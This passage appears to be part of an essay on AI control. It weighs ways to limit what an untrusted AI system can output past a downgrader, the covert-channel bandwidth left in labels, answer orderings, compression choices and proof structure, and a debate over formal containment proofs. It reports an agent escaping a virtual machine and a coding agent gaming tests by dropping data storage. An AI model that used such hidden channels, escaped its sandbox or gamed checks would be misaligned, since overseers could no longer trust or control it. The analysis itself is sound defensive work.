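Filters are also hard to write for ordinary text, because "publish nothing confidential" is harder to define than "publish the total". A D that searches outgoing text for known secrets can miss one that S has reworded or encoded. Raman's page links to a September 2026 note in which the OpenShell team describes a simple experiment and concludes that redaction at the network layer "isn't enough".

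### Limiting the answers

If D cannot judge what S writes, the operator can reduce the number of things that S is able to write.

Suppose S reads scans and D accepts only the labels "urgent", "routine" or "nothing found". Each label then carries at most log2(3) = 1.58 bits. Because the list is short, the operator can work out in advance what each wrong label would lead to, and can have doctors recheck a sample. But a hostile S can still label an urgent case "routine". Over 10,000 patients, the labels can also carry up to about 15,800 bits, almost as much as 1,000 tokens of text. S could use them to encode something else, but it would have to give wrong labels to do so. The main drawback of the short list is that S can't explain a finding or mention anything not on the list.

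Some questions have only one correct answer, and D may be able to recognise it. Suppose S receives a request from outside for the prime factors of 1,001. They are 7, 11 and 13, and D can check this by multiplying them and testing whether each is prime. S could still choose their order, and three different factors have six possible orders, which can carry 2.58 bits. The order of 20 different factors can carry about 61 bits. If D accepts only ascending order, S can choose only whether and when to answer.

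This is the strongest of these restrictions. The question alone determines the content of an accepted answer, so that content reveals nothing about the confidential records. The answer is certain to be correct, but a correct answer can still do harm. If the number is part of someone's public encryption key, its factors are what an attacker needs. The restriction also suits few tasks, because a report, a design or a computer program rarely has a single correct version, and even when it does, D may have no quick way to recognise it.

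A more flexible rule is to accept any output that passes a small, trusted checker. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, discusses lean-zip, a data compression program with a formal proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. If S has compressed a public document, D could apply the same test to that one file by decompressing it and comparing the result with the original.

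The test guarantees that the recipient gets the right document, but compression formats usually allow many different files that decompress to the same data. If k of them pass the test, S can use its choice of file to send up to log2(k) bits about the confidential records it has also read. D can prevent this by recompressing the document with its own program, but this loses any improvement S had found. The test would also accept a file that S had not made any smaller.

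Mathematical proofs have the same weakness. A small program can check a long proof, so the reader doesn't need to trust its author, which makes proofs an attractive output for an untrusted system. *Turing Agent* (Hu, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that turns research mathematics into machine-checked proofs. One difficult problem needed about a hundred verified auxiliary claims. An author who could put a hundred claims in any order could encode about 525 bits in the order alone, and more in the claims' names. In practice, some claims depend on others, which reduces the number of possible orders. D could prevent this by checking the proof and publishing only that the theorem is true, but the reader would then not learn why it is true.

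A checker also accepts whatever meets the stated requirement, even if that requirement is wrong. In an example from Lorica, a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result still passed every test. Hu measured a related problem in mathematics, where Turing Agent formalized problems faithfully in only about 57% to 62% of cases on a benchmark from theoretical computer science. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

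### The dispute over containment proofs

Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits, in which the model GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine often enough to convince the tester that such machines cannot contain capable agents. The tester blamed the amount of software that an agent can attack, and noted that even adding a display increases it. A proof of isolation can rule out such attacks for the parts of a system that it covers, but proofs often leave out devices, as those for seL4 and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine do.

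Better engineering without a proof might also have helped. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thinks even an openly available model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have carried out the kind of escape that happened at OpenAI. Ptacek thinks this surprises only people who assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes.

*The Sandboxing Manifesto* argues for containment more generally, on the grounds that a sandbox replaces the question of whether to trust an agent with the question of whether to trust a specification. This is a good trade when the specification is simple. People can understand "S cannot change K", but nobody can predict what a language model will do by reading its billions of parameters. In the running example, the proof rules out all but three of the possible direct flows, so reviewers can concentrate on those. But the copying downgrader also satisfies the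 specification, so reviewers who trust the arrows alone have not examined the flow that matters most.

Some researchers want proofs to cover an AI system's effects on the world as well as its sandbox. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the model. The paper compares advanced AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. It argues that developers should have to show evidence that justifies high confidence in the safety of any system above a certain level of risk or capability. It also argues that systems with such guarantees could remain competitive with those without them.

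Critics object that the guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. The proof that S cannot alter K needs a model of a processor and a kernel, which engineers can write down and test. A proof that S's advice is harmless would need a model of the people who read it, including what else they know and what they will do next. Bell's call for a "faithful representation" of the system faced the same difficulty.

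The advocates have the stronger argument where the output is narrow. If D publishes only prime factors in ascending order, a specification can cover everything S can transmit. The critics have the stronger argument for free text and computer programs, where the specification would have to define harmless advice or a safe program. Making proofs easier to produce would not settle this. Hu's agents can already prove difficult theorems, but they often fail to state a problem faithfully, and deciding which effects are acceptable is harder than translating mathematics.

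Commercial pressure favours wide channels. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that the company now routinely gives its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier, and that its developers are more productive as a result. It also distinguishes the likelihood of a failure from the damage a failure could do, and says that better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood. The possible damage grows with the agent's access. An operator can reduce the possible damage by replacing a free-text answer with a choice of three labels, but the agent could then no longer give a developer a working program.
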